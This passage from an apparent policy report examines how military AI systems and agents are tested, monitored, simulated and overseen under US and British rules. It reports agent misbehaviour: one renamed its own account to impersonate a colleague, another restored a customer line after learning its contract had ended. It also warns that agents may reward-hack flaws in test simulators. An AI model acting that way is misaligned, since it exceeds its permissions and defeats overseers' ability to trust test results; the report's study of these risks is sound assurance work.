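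Recovery depends on noticing the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In a separate example from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. The analysis covered only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents recover.

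Wang and colleagues also calculate how much recovering from errors could matter. In their illustrative model, an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing permanent failure at each later step. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never corrects an error, and about 60% survive if it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step.

One remedy is to save the agent's state regularly so that it can go back and try again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised success on long tasks. However, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures they examined. A command staff may also have to deal with orders that have already been carried out, such as trucks that have left on the agent's instructions.

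All this favours testing whole tasks over multiplying the success rates of single steps. If runs are independent, 59 clean runs of the 20-step task support a claim of 95% success, even if errors within a run are related. Testers also need to examine the steps the system took. Huang studied 456 runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. The usual outcome-based score marked 231 as failures. Adding checks on the rules, the reasons for each action and early warning signs raised the number of flagged runs to 407. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but others are plainly real. In one run scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway.

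### Keeping the evidence current

Listing the conditions that void an assurance case helps only if somebody notices when they occur. Analysts can easily measure the launcher detector's precision in service by checking each alarm, but its detection rate is harder to measure because a missed launcher raises no alarm. In the countryside example, the five missed launchers were among 98,906 unflagged objects, or about one in 20,000. It makes more sense to monitor the conditions in the assurance case, such as snow, camera angle and model version. The unit can also park a few of its own launchers where the satellite will see them and check whether the detector flags them.

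An agent first needs a behavioural baseline. Richard and colleagues suggest measuring how much its actions normally vary by running it repeatedly on the same task, with the same version, tools and starting memory. Monitoring software can then flag behaviour outside that range. Some monitors keep adjusting the baseline to recent behaviour, which avoids needless alarms but can hide a slow decline. Richard and colleagues therefore also propose keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and feeding it a sample of live inputs. A growing difference between the copy and the fielded agent suggests that accumulated memory has changed the agent's behaviour.

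A difference between the fielded agent and the copy does not show which is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful. Comparing them also won't reveal a change in the outside world that makes both fail. If testers decide that the new behaviour is acceptable, they need to repeat the runs and record a fresh baseline so that they don't keep comparing the agent with a system no longer in use.

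An expiry date on a test result covers changes that monitoring misses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons from aircraft certification, recommends that governance documents state which events end their validity, how long they last if no such event occurs, and who has to start the revalidation. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes attaching an exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies to each piece of evidence. A change to the system then voids only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, retraining the detector would void its measured detection rate, but adding a new map display would not. Srivastava says that nobody has yet validated the method.

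Testers have little evidence for choosing the date. If earlier versions of the detector lost about half a percentage point of detection a month, the two-point margin between 92% and 90% would last about four months. Testers have no such record for a new kind of agent, and Richard and colleagues list how much change should trigger a retest as one of the main unsolved problems.

Fielding a system in stages limits the harm its errors can do while evidence is gathered. The detector might first run alongside the analysts without showing them its alarms, then go to one unit, and then to the rest. Each move would depend on meeting a written condition. The silent stage would reveal launchers that the analysts found and the detector missed, and such misses are hard to discover later. However, months of use on a quiet border would provide little evidence of how the detector would perform in a war.

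*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides assurance into three phases. Most of the team work at CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. In the first phase, developers define the system's scope, its claims and the evidence each claim needs, and write an assurance plan. In the second, they test and improve the system until the people named in the plan accept the assurance case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, they monitor the system, control changes and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

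The framework therefore already includes monitoring and repeated assessment, and its regular reviews could catch undeclared changes. It has no procedure for measuring normal variation or setting a fresh baseline, and it does not require staged fielding or give each piece of evidence its own expiry date. Its main claim is that the system will work without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". The detector's scope is a region, a satellite and the hours of daylight, but the scope of an agent that can acquire tools may change in service.

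The two papers are most useful together, since the framework gives an order of work and the ten claims describe what testers of an agent would have to show. Neither paper sets a pass mark. Kapusta and colleagues also let each programme choose its methods and roles, and concede that programmes need more detail before they can apply the framework.

### Who answers for the decision?

If testing never ends and approval is always provisional, nobody has to take responsibility for the approval. A traditional operational test ended with a report, after which an official decided whether to approve the weapon. Under continuous testing, the tester can say that the results were interim, the programme manager that more tests were coming, and the commander that nobody had said to stop. Continuous testing also makes it tempting to field a system first and call its early months of use a test. In War on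 the Rocks (2025), two former Pentagon directors of operational testing warned of the risks of fielding software-defined systems without rigorous evaluation.

Richard and colleagues accept that the decision to field an agent becomes "a continuing act", so they give each remaining uncertainty an owner and a set of expiry conditions. Srivastava's method similarly requires a named authority to approve a system for a limited period. For the launcher detector, the record might name a colonel who approves version 4 for the border region until 30 June, after which anyone who wants to use it needs a new signature. It might also name a major who checks the snow, the satellite and the model version every week and must order a retest if any of them goes outside its limit.

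In principle, this makes somebody more accountable than a single approval lasting decades would. It is also compatible with the continuous evaluation that official policy now favours. The US Army's test command plans its campaigns around the decisions leaders must make, according to *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The National Academies committee also asked for continuous oversight and individual responsibility.

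If the detector stays on after 1 July unless somebody objects, the date has very little effect. If it switches off automatically, a unit may lose it during a battle. A reasonable compromise would let a named commander extend the approval for a few weeks by giving written reasons, although extensions can become routine too. The owner also needs money to retest the system and the power to withdraw it, and Srivastava notes that R-BED creates no such authority.

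Named owners and expiry conditions deal with the objection fairly well for the detector, because a major with a weather map can check most of the conditions. They work less well for an agent with a long memory, whose behaviour may drift from what was tested even if nothing on the major's list changes. Until testers know how much this drift matters, it is safer to give such agents short approvals that expire on a fixed date, whatever the monitors show.

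## Can simulation stand in for live trials?

Short approvals with fixed expiry dates require regular new trials, and live ranges cannot provide enough of them. The imaginary ministry would need about 38 ranges for its 40 high-risk systems alone. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but they provide evidence of how a system performs in a model of the world, so somebody has to show that the model is close enough to the real world for the claim in question.

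### How a test simulation works

A simulation of the drone-warning system combines several models. A flight model moves the drone, and a terrain model supplies the hills and buildings that hide it. Sensor models calculate the signals the radar would receive and generate the images the camera would record, allowing for weather and jamming. A threat model determines how the enemy flies and when they use jamming.

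Testers usually don't need to simulate the AI itself. They can feed the simulated pictures to the same program that the air base will use, which is called software-in-the-loop testing. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they also connect real equipment, such as the processor that runs the program. A real operator can sit at the console and decide whether to shoot.

Errors early in this chain carry through to later steps. If the terrain model leaves out a row of trees, the simulated radar picks up the drone too early, giving the operator several seconds he would not have in reality. No single organisation knows enough to check every link, so DoD (2024), the Pentagon's instruction on simulation, divides the work. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over models of foreign forces, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain, and each armed service validates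 the models of its own equipment.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The same instruction defines three checks. Verification checks whether the simulation matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation assesses how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use. For example, a radar simulation can pass verification but fail validation if its specification left out rain.

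DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the procedure for operational tests, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The agency that will run the operational test writes an accreditation plan, which states what the simulation is for, how well it must perform and how much uncertainty is acceptable.
2. The simulation's managers plan the checks and the live data they will need.
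3. They compare the models with live data, starting with components and working up to the complete system.
4. Before each live test they record what the simulation predicts. Afterwards they compare the prediction with the result, correct the model and repeat.
5. The agency accredits the simulation for the part of the operating envelope in which the checks are complete.
6. Only then do testers make the runs that count.

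If engineers adjust the model in the fourth step until it reproduces 30 live flights, they cannot use those same flights to test it, just as they cannot test a detector on its training images. They need new flights to find out whether the adjustments helped.

The choice of metrics for comparing simulated and live data also matters. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), which the 2024 manual replaced, told planners to name the metrics they would use. Suppose radars in live trials detect drones at distances from two to six kilometres, with an average of four. A simulation that always gives four kilometres matches the average but never produces the late detections that let drones through.

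A simulation can give wrong results even when each of its component models is sound. DOT&E's *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0* treats checking the integrated simulation as more important than checking every part. DoD also requires programmes to confirm that separately accredited models, built on different assumptions, do not produce wrong results when combined.

Britain's written guidance was much less detailed when the Ministry of Defence last overhauled it. *JSP 939 Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023) concentrates on training and on reusing what the ministry already owns. Its sections on test and evaluation, threat models, digital twins (detailed digital copies of real systems) and AI each contained only a note that the relevant specialists would complete it later.

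### What 30 live flights can buy

Testers can combine simulation with live trials. Suppose they want to know the drone-warning system's average warning time, the seconds between the alert and the drone crossing the fence. They pick 30 scenarios at random from the operating envelope, fly them live, and run the same 30 in simulation with the same flight paths and weather. Then they simulate another 10,000 scenarios drawn from the same envelope.

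| Trials | Average warning time |
|---|---|
| 30 live flights | 41 seconds |
| The same 30 in simulation | 46 seconds |
| 10,000 further simulated flights | 44 seconds |

The simulation is too optimistic by five seconds on the scenarios where testers can check it. They therefore correct the large simulated average by the mean difference between live and simulated results:

44 + (41 − 46) = 39 seconds.

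This is lower than the live average because the 30 scenarios happened to be slightly easy. The simulation gave 46 seconds for them and 44 for scenarios in general.

The gain in precision depends on *r*, the correlation between live and simulated results. It is 1 if the simulation ranks and spaces the scenarios exactly as reality does, and 0 if it cannot tell an easy scenario from a hard one. Let both sets of results have the same variance, σ². The difference between a live result and its simulated twin then has variance

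σ² + σ² − 2*r*σ² = 2σ²(1 − *r*).

With very many simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from averaging 30 of these differences, so the variance of the corrected estimate is about 2σ²(1 − *r*) ÷ 30. An average of *n* live trials alone has variance σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of live trials that the combination is worth:

*n* = 30 ÷ (2(1 − *r*)).

When the simulation is poor, testers can improve on this by adding only part of its correction. The adjusted estimate is the live average plus a weight *w* times the gap between the two simulated averages. If live and simulated results have equal variances, the best weight is *r*, and the 30 flights then give as precise an estimate as 30 ÷ (1 − *r*²) flights would without simulation.

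| Correlation | Worth in live trials, full correction | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 158 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 33 |
| 0 | 15 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the full correction gains nothing, and below that it makes the estimate worse than the live flights alone. A correlation of 0.9 more than halves the margin of error. If warning times have a standard deviation of ten seconds, the 30 live flights alone give an average of 41 seconds, with a 95% margin of 3.7 seconds either way. Combining them with the simulation gives 39 seconds, with a margin of 1.7.

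Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.95, which would make the flights equivalent to between 75 and about 310 live trials. Testers who plan a small live campaign because the measured correlation is high should keep some flights in reserve.

None of this applies to conditions that nobody has tried live. Suppose the simulation predicts 35 seconds of warning in fog, but none of the 30 live flights took place in fog. Subtracting five seconds gives 30 seconds. If the simulated fog is too thin, the real figure might be ten seconds, and the 30 pairs would not reveal the error because none of them include fog. Running more simulated flights would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error, because they would use the same simulated fog.

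The method also does little to show that failures are rare. The system's real failure rate cannot exceed its simulated failure rate plus the rate of hidden failures, which are cases that succeed in simulation but fail live. If 30 matched flights contain no hidden failures, the hidden rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that limit below 1% takes 299 matched flights, as many as testers needed without simulation. They can use fewer only if they make further assumptions about how the simulation goes wrong.

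### The F-35's missing enemy

In the largest public example, testers of the F-35, an American fighter designed to survive modern air defences, used simulation only for conditions that no open-air range could offer. Those ranges have too few enemy weapons and lack the newest ones, so the test plan called for 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. Pilots there fly from cockpits linked to a digital model of the F-35, amid simulated terrain, aircraft and missiles. In 2020, DOT&E called the simulator the only place, apart from actual combat against a comparable enemy, where testers could adequately evaluate the aircraft.

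The programme office took over work on the F-35 simulator from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the schedule then slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed, because the government team had underestimated the effort of joining so many models and accrediting the result. Three research institutions examined the project in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and people.

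To validate the simulator, the team compared the performance of its parts, and of the whole, with data from real flights. Instruments on the ranges record where each aircraft is and calculate in real time which simulated shots would have hit. Without such data, DOT&E warned, the simulator "could provide misleading results" to officials, troops and Congress. The flights could confirm how the F-35's sensors behaved against the threats available on a range, but not directly what happens against many newer threats at once. For those scenarios, the evidence depends on separately checked models still being right when combined.

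An F-35 committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2023) records that 65 known deficiencies remained, affecting the models of the F-35, the surroundings and other forces. DOT&E examined the workarounds, judged that the test would be adequate and let it proceed. Pilots completed all 64 missions within the month. They defended against aircraft in 11 missions and against cruise missiles in 22, and in the other 31 they combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

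The open-air work had been spread over more than three years. In testimony to Congress, Schmidt (2024), then DOT&E's director, counted 89 open-air missions, 75 live weapon events and 64 simulated missions. The simulator supplied 42% of the missions, excluding weapon events. The Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation* describes the two sets of results as parts of a single assessment, so the simulator supplemented the live missions rather than replacing them.

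DOT&E sent its classified report to decision-makers in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2024). The simulator's results made it possible to finish the test that the law requires before such an approval. But Lockheed Martin had already built 628 F-35s for the American services by the end of September 2023, so any fault in the aircraft that the simulator revealed would have been expensive to correct.

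Outsiders cannot tell how much the simulated missions influenced the approval. *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, an analysis by the American watchdog group POGO, draws on a copy of the test report with the conclusions blacked out. POGO thinks the remaining text shows that the aircraft was not ready. DOT&E says the simulator made adequate testing possible, but DOT&E had championed the simulator's development, so it is not a neutral judge.

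The censored report still shows two problems that the live missions revealed. Testers struggled to launch four F-35s of the same variant together because so many needed repair. Every F-35A flight used an aircraft whose radar-evading surfaces did not meet the required standard. Unless programmers had thought to include broken parts and worn coatings, 64 simulated missions would have revealed neither problem.

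Accreditation also goes out of date. The next F-35 software planned for testing in the simulator first flew in December 2021, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* puts its formal accreditation there in early fiscal year 2027, about five years later. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one more delivery of the digital aircraft after a release due in 2026. A ministry that can run a supplier's actual AI program in the simulator does not have to wait for a digital copy, but it still has to keep the models of sensors, terrain and enemy weapons up to date.

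### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved from simulation into flight. In August 2020, an AI agent made by Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights. The agent had its opponent's exact position throughout, which no real sensor would have provided.

In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force began flying AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's programme manager said the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulated results. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DARPA. That month, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

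The number of changed lines shows that the win in simulation came early in the work, but it does not measure the simulator's errors, since engineers rewrite software for many reasons. The agents could make their worst mistakes on a computer, and the team then learned from flights what to correct. DARPA's results are therefore better evidence that simulation helps develop an AI pilot than that it can prove the pilot is safe.

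DARPA also said that the safety pilots, who could switch off the AI at any time, did not need to do so during the dogfights. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if all 21 flights had needed no intervention, they would only have supported an intervention rate below 13% per flight, and the software kept changing between flights. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights.

### Two British trials

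Project Zeus, at Radnor Range in Wales, uses simulation to prepare for live tests of autonomous systems. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that testers gather evidence in a layered digital copy of the range, then check it on the range itself. The range and a group of companies showed the method over three days to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research body.

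Copying one real range is a sensible way to limit the problem. Testers can measure its ground and weather precisely and repeat simulated runs live there, as the 30 matched flights require. The ministry expects the method to be faster and more efficient. To check that, it would need to record how often live results contradicted simulated ones and how many live runs each system still needed. Close agreement between simulated and live results in a Welsh valley would also be weak evidence that simulations of a desert or a city were accurate.

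A cyber-defence project in another Dstl programme compared two environments. QinetiQ, a British defence company, evaluated AI agents that three other companies had built and trained to protect a military network. It first evaluated them in PrimAITE, the simulator they had trained in, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both represented a military communications network with ordinary users and two types of automated attacker.

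QinetiQ scored how well the network's users could carry out four missions, so its measure was close to a measure of effectiveness. It compared a network with no attack and no defending agent, a network under attack, and a network where the agent was trying to repair the damage. It also ran the agent without an attack to see whether the agent disrupted the users. Testers of other protective systems could copy this check, because an agent that disconnects every suspicious computer may stop every attack but also stop users from carrying out their missions.

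The move to PalisAIDE exposed gaps caused by differences in how the two environments were set up, and the evaluators concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. QinetiQ is reporting on its own work and gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how large the gaps were. Only the winning agent was tested in PalisAIDE, so nobody can say whether the ranking would have held there. An agent may come first in a simulator because it has learned the most about that particular simulator.

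The same risk arises whenever developers train an agent in the simulator that testers later use to judge it. The agent could learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as an attacker who always pauses at the same point, and testers using the same simulator could miss this reward hacking. Testers withhold a detector's test images from its developers, and it would be consistent to withhold a second simulator, or at least some of its models and settings, from an agent's developers.

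### Synthetic test data

Simulators can also produce synthetic data, such as still images and sensor recordings. Detectors may react to details in this data that people don't notice. In *Synthetic data is not a shortcut*, Collins, Clay and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Faculty, the British AI company where they work. A model had to detect a target in images made from sound recordings, with few real examples of the target available.

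The synthetic images tended to have a lower spectral centroid than real images, meaning they had less fine detail relative to coarse detail. Image-recognition networks are sensitive to such differences. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested each model on both kinds. When the training included synthetic images, the two scores were not almost equal, as they would have been if synthetic data were a good substitute.

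The models' internal representations also formed separate clusters for real and synthetic images, and for images with and without a target. A model may therefore use an image's source as a clue to whether it contains a target. If most of the training targets are synthetic, it could learn to associate the look of a synthetic image with a target, much as the radar networks learned to recognise vehicles by the ground around them.

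This was a proof of concept on one task, and a different generator might do better. Its main recommendation, to score every model on both real and synthetic data and treat the difference as a warning, is still practical. Testers could also use the difference as a correction, like the five seconds in the drone example, but only for the kinds of scene in the real set. Synthetic data is attractive because real data is scarce, but that scarcity also makes the difference harder to measure precisely. With 20 real targets and a measured detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

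### What simulation adds and what it leaves out

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. Testers can simulate a near-collision or a jammed radio thousands of times, and if one combination of darkness, fog and jamming makes the system fail, they can confirm the failure with a few live flights. A simulated failure therefore needs much less supporting evidence than a simulated success.

Simulation can also estimate how often the system fails during a rare event, but data on how often the event occurs has to come from elsewhere. If the system fails in half of all simulated ambushes, its failure rate in war still depends on how often the enemy ambushes it.

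Secrecy is another good reason to simulate. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists security among the reasons some tests cannot take place on open ranges, where an opponent may be able to watch or listen. Simulation also allows more runs than live trials, but the gain is smaller when people take part. Software alone can simulate thousands of battles overnight, while pilots in a simulator fly in real time and need rest. The F-35 simulator completed its 64 missions quickly by the standards of a live range, but did not approach 10,000 runs.

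The enemy is harder to simulate than the aircraft. According to DOT&E, rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them, and recent tests of ships' electronic-warfare equipment had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. People playing the enemy's commanders can surprise the defenders with new tactics, but they cannot use a weapon that nobody has modelled. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated tools, possibly including shared threat models. This would avoid duplicated work and make results easier to compare, but a mistake in a shared model would affect every system tested against it.

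Live trials share some of simulation's limits in reproducing human stress. A cockpit on the ground cannot reproduce the sustained forces of a hard turn, as a real flight can. But operators do not expect the enemy to kill them in either setting, so testers learn little from either about how a frightened operator treats an AI's advice. Fatigue is easier to reproduce, because testers can run a simulator through the night.

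Live trials use models too. On American ranges, emulators imitate enemy radars, and computers calculate whether a simulated missile would have hit. If the range and the simulator use the same missile model, an error in it will affect both results equally, so comparing them won't reveal it and their correlation will look better than it should. Real missile firings guard against this, which is one reason to keep some however good the simulator becomes.

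Only live trials can reveal physical effects that nobody thought to model. In the drone example, these might be heat haze over the runway or a flock of starlings that the radar merges with the drone. Engineers can improve the simulator by adding each effect they discover, so live flights are most useful in conditions where the simulator has been checked least.

### How many live flights remain

For the ministry's 40 high-risk systems, suppose testers fly 30 matched scenarios in each condition that an update might affect and leave the rest to simulation. On the same update schedule as before (all eight conditions once a year, two conditions three times), that comes to

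40 × (8 + 3 × 2) × 30 = 16,800 live flights a year.

Between three and four ranges could handle this, compared with 38 for an all-live programme. With a good simulator, these flights would measure average performance well. But 30 flights per condition are too few to support the original claim of a failure rate below 1% in every condition.

The ministry could restore the stronger claim in the one condition where it matters most by flying 299 matched scenarios instead of 30, once a year for each system. This would add 10,760 flights and bring the total needed to between five and six ranges. It would only work if a range can stage that condition. Ranges could not stage a massed raid with the enemy's newest jammers, so there would be no matched flights and the claim would depend on the models alone.

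## Who tests defence AI today, and under what rules?

Under American law and policy, several organisations divide the work of ordering these flights, paying for them and acting on bad results. Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing under policies set by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Each armed service has its own agency for operational testing. DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of every major programme, as GAO explains in its December 2025 review of weapons testing.

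None of these testers decides whether to buy the weapon. By law, a major programme cannot enter full-rate production until it has finished operational testing and DOT&E has reported, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. A critical report can embarrass the Pentagon in front of Congress, but it cannot stop the purchase.

Much military AI probably never reaches DOT&E, whose oversight list had 173 weapon programmes in 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials at CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the real total was higher. The two lists are hard to match because one aircraft may contain several uses of AI, while a tool that sorts personnel files is not a weapon programme. CDAO leads policy for such tools, and the service or agency that uses them has to apply it.

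CDAO used to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's review *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Some analysts feared that this would sideline the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had instead helped the office move faster. More important for testing, one official now sets the policy for developmental tests and oversees the office that has to field AI quickly.

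### The test office after the cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year. DOT&E issued six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October, before a government-wide pause in November. The full cut would have raised the number of programmes on the office's list from 1.4 to 5.8 per civilian, excluding military staff. Staffing later partly recovered, so the actual ratio lies between the two.

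GAO examined the results in June 2026. DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programmes, said they had been assigned more programmes or ones in unfamiliar fields. A halt to one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers also thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim is hard to check, since a fall in reported faults could mean better weapons or worse reporting. Losing specialists probably matters more for AI than for most equipment, because an expert on ship armour, for example, can't easily tell whether test images leaked into a model's training data.

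The same officers worried about the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. They told GAO that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

### Thirty days and a board that can waive rules

In January 2026 Hegseth made speed an explicit goal. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) directs CDAO to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement.

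A testing rule's protection therefore depends on where it is written down:

| Testing rule | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of a major weapon before full-rate production | Statute | No |
| Assessment of major AI systems under Section 1533 (described below) | Statute | No |
| Test data that the developers have not seen | Department manual | Yes |
| Criteria for retesting a fielded AI system | Department manual | Yes |
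| CDAO's four test frameworks | Guidance | No waiver needed, because they do not bind programmes |

Most of the rules written specifically for learned systems are in the lower half of the table. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has used this power on tests.

The strategy also requires CDAO to report monthly on how fast its leading projects deploy, and to develop measures of usage and mission impact that will largely decide future funding. Mission impact is close to uplift, the gain that people get from working with the AI. Usage is a much poorer guide to uplift, because it will also be high when an operator accepts everything the software suggests, right or wrong.

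President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes assurance one of four "pillars" of policy and requires agencies to test the AI they adopt. It set these tasks:

- By early September, the Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which it must then review every year.
- By the same date, officials had to produce a plan for computing facilities that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.
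- By early October, the Pentagon, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI to two White House officials.

The methods could become the common procedure that NSCAI asked for in 2021. But the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate", so suppliers and outside researchers may never see some of them.

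Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption, but the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that updates a model on its own servers can void an assurance case without the military noticing. A contract with this clause would at least require the supplier to seek approval first.

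### Section 1533

Congress has ordered a common assessment of AI models. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team for this under the head of CDAO, with members from the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, gives the full text.

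The team has to write one framework for assessing AI models across the department. Congress has in effect outlined a common standard and left the team to work out the details. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, requirements for documenting how a model was developed, and methods and time periods for validating it. It must also cover security and ethical principles, and explain how the Pentagon can rely on assessments by other agencies. The level of assessment must match the risk of each use.

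The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system. A system is major if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is part of an information system, or materially affects one, that the government classes as high-impact or whose compromise would cause serious harm.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own business.

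The third condition exempts systems used only for research or testing, and almost nothing else. The second excludes many more systems. The imaginary drone-warning system, with 40 operators at one air base, would not count, even though its mistakes could kill people. A personnel tool with 600 users could count if it is connected to an important enough network. The section does not define "user", so it is unclear how the threshold applies to a drone that flies without an operator. The threshold works better for general-purpose language models, which would go to three million staff under the January strategy.

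| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The Pentagon has named organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | The framework is complete |
| 1 January 2028 | The Pentagon has assessed all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes, and a successor takes over its duties |

The Pentagon has only seven months between the framework and the last assessment. If a quarter of the 378 known uses of AI were major systems, it would have to assess about three a week.

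There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon formed the team by June 2026. This is hard to check because Section 1533 requires the Secretary to brief Congress within 30 days after completing each step, so a step that is never completed triggers no briefing, and the briefings don't have to be public. The section also sets no pass mark and does not specify what happens to a system that performs badly.

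Congress gave some testers firmer protection in the same act. Under Section 1507, the Secretary must give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The fiscal 2027 bill could change these rules, but it was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported a bill on 16 June, and the House passed one on 22 July. Negotiators released their text on 8 December, but neither chamber voted on it that day. Smith (2026) wrote in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee would take it up the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary government funding.

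Three sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) deal directly with testing. Section 212 concerns DOT&E's annual reports and its deputy directors, a rank the 2025 reorganisation abolished. Section 217 covers a test repository and regional test hubs, and Section 218 covers an alternative testing route for designated programmes. Section 1533 remains as enacted unless a new act amends it.

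### What the auditors found

In its December 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of successful companies: involving testers early, testing in short repeated cycles, using digital copies of the product and asking users for feedback throughout. GAO also visited three test organisations and read the plans of eight weapon programmes. It found some of the four practices in the rules for software and urgent purchases, but few in the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending.

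Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Navy would not require its test plans to include agreements on continuing feedback from users. The article also reports that Air Force officials struggled to get timely data on the T-7A, a new training jet, and had trouble transferring the large files.

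The review covers weapons in general rather than AI, and it assesses written policies. It does not show that weapons tested in the recommended way turn out better, and commercial products, unlike weapons, don't have to work under enemy attack. Even so, testers of a frequently retrained model need short cycles and early access to data. In November 2025, after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, a large change that the review does not cover.

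The October 2026 review looked at responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its programme to make AI safe and trustworthy. The auditors surveyed ten services, agencies and commands in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. Nine had set up, or started to set up, an oversight body in their guidance. But according to EconoTimes, four respondents had identified no operational risks in the system they were asked about, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment.

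Ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are across the department, and the survey predates the January strategy, so it cannot measure the strategy's effects. The staffing figures are more certain. By February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

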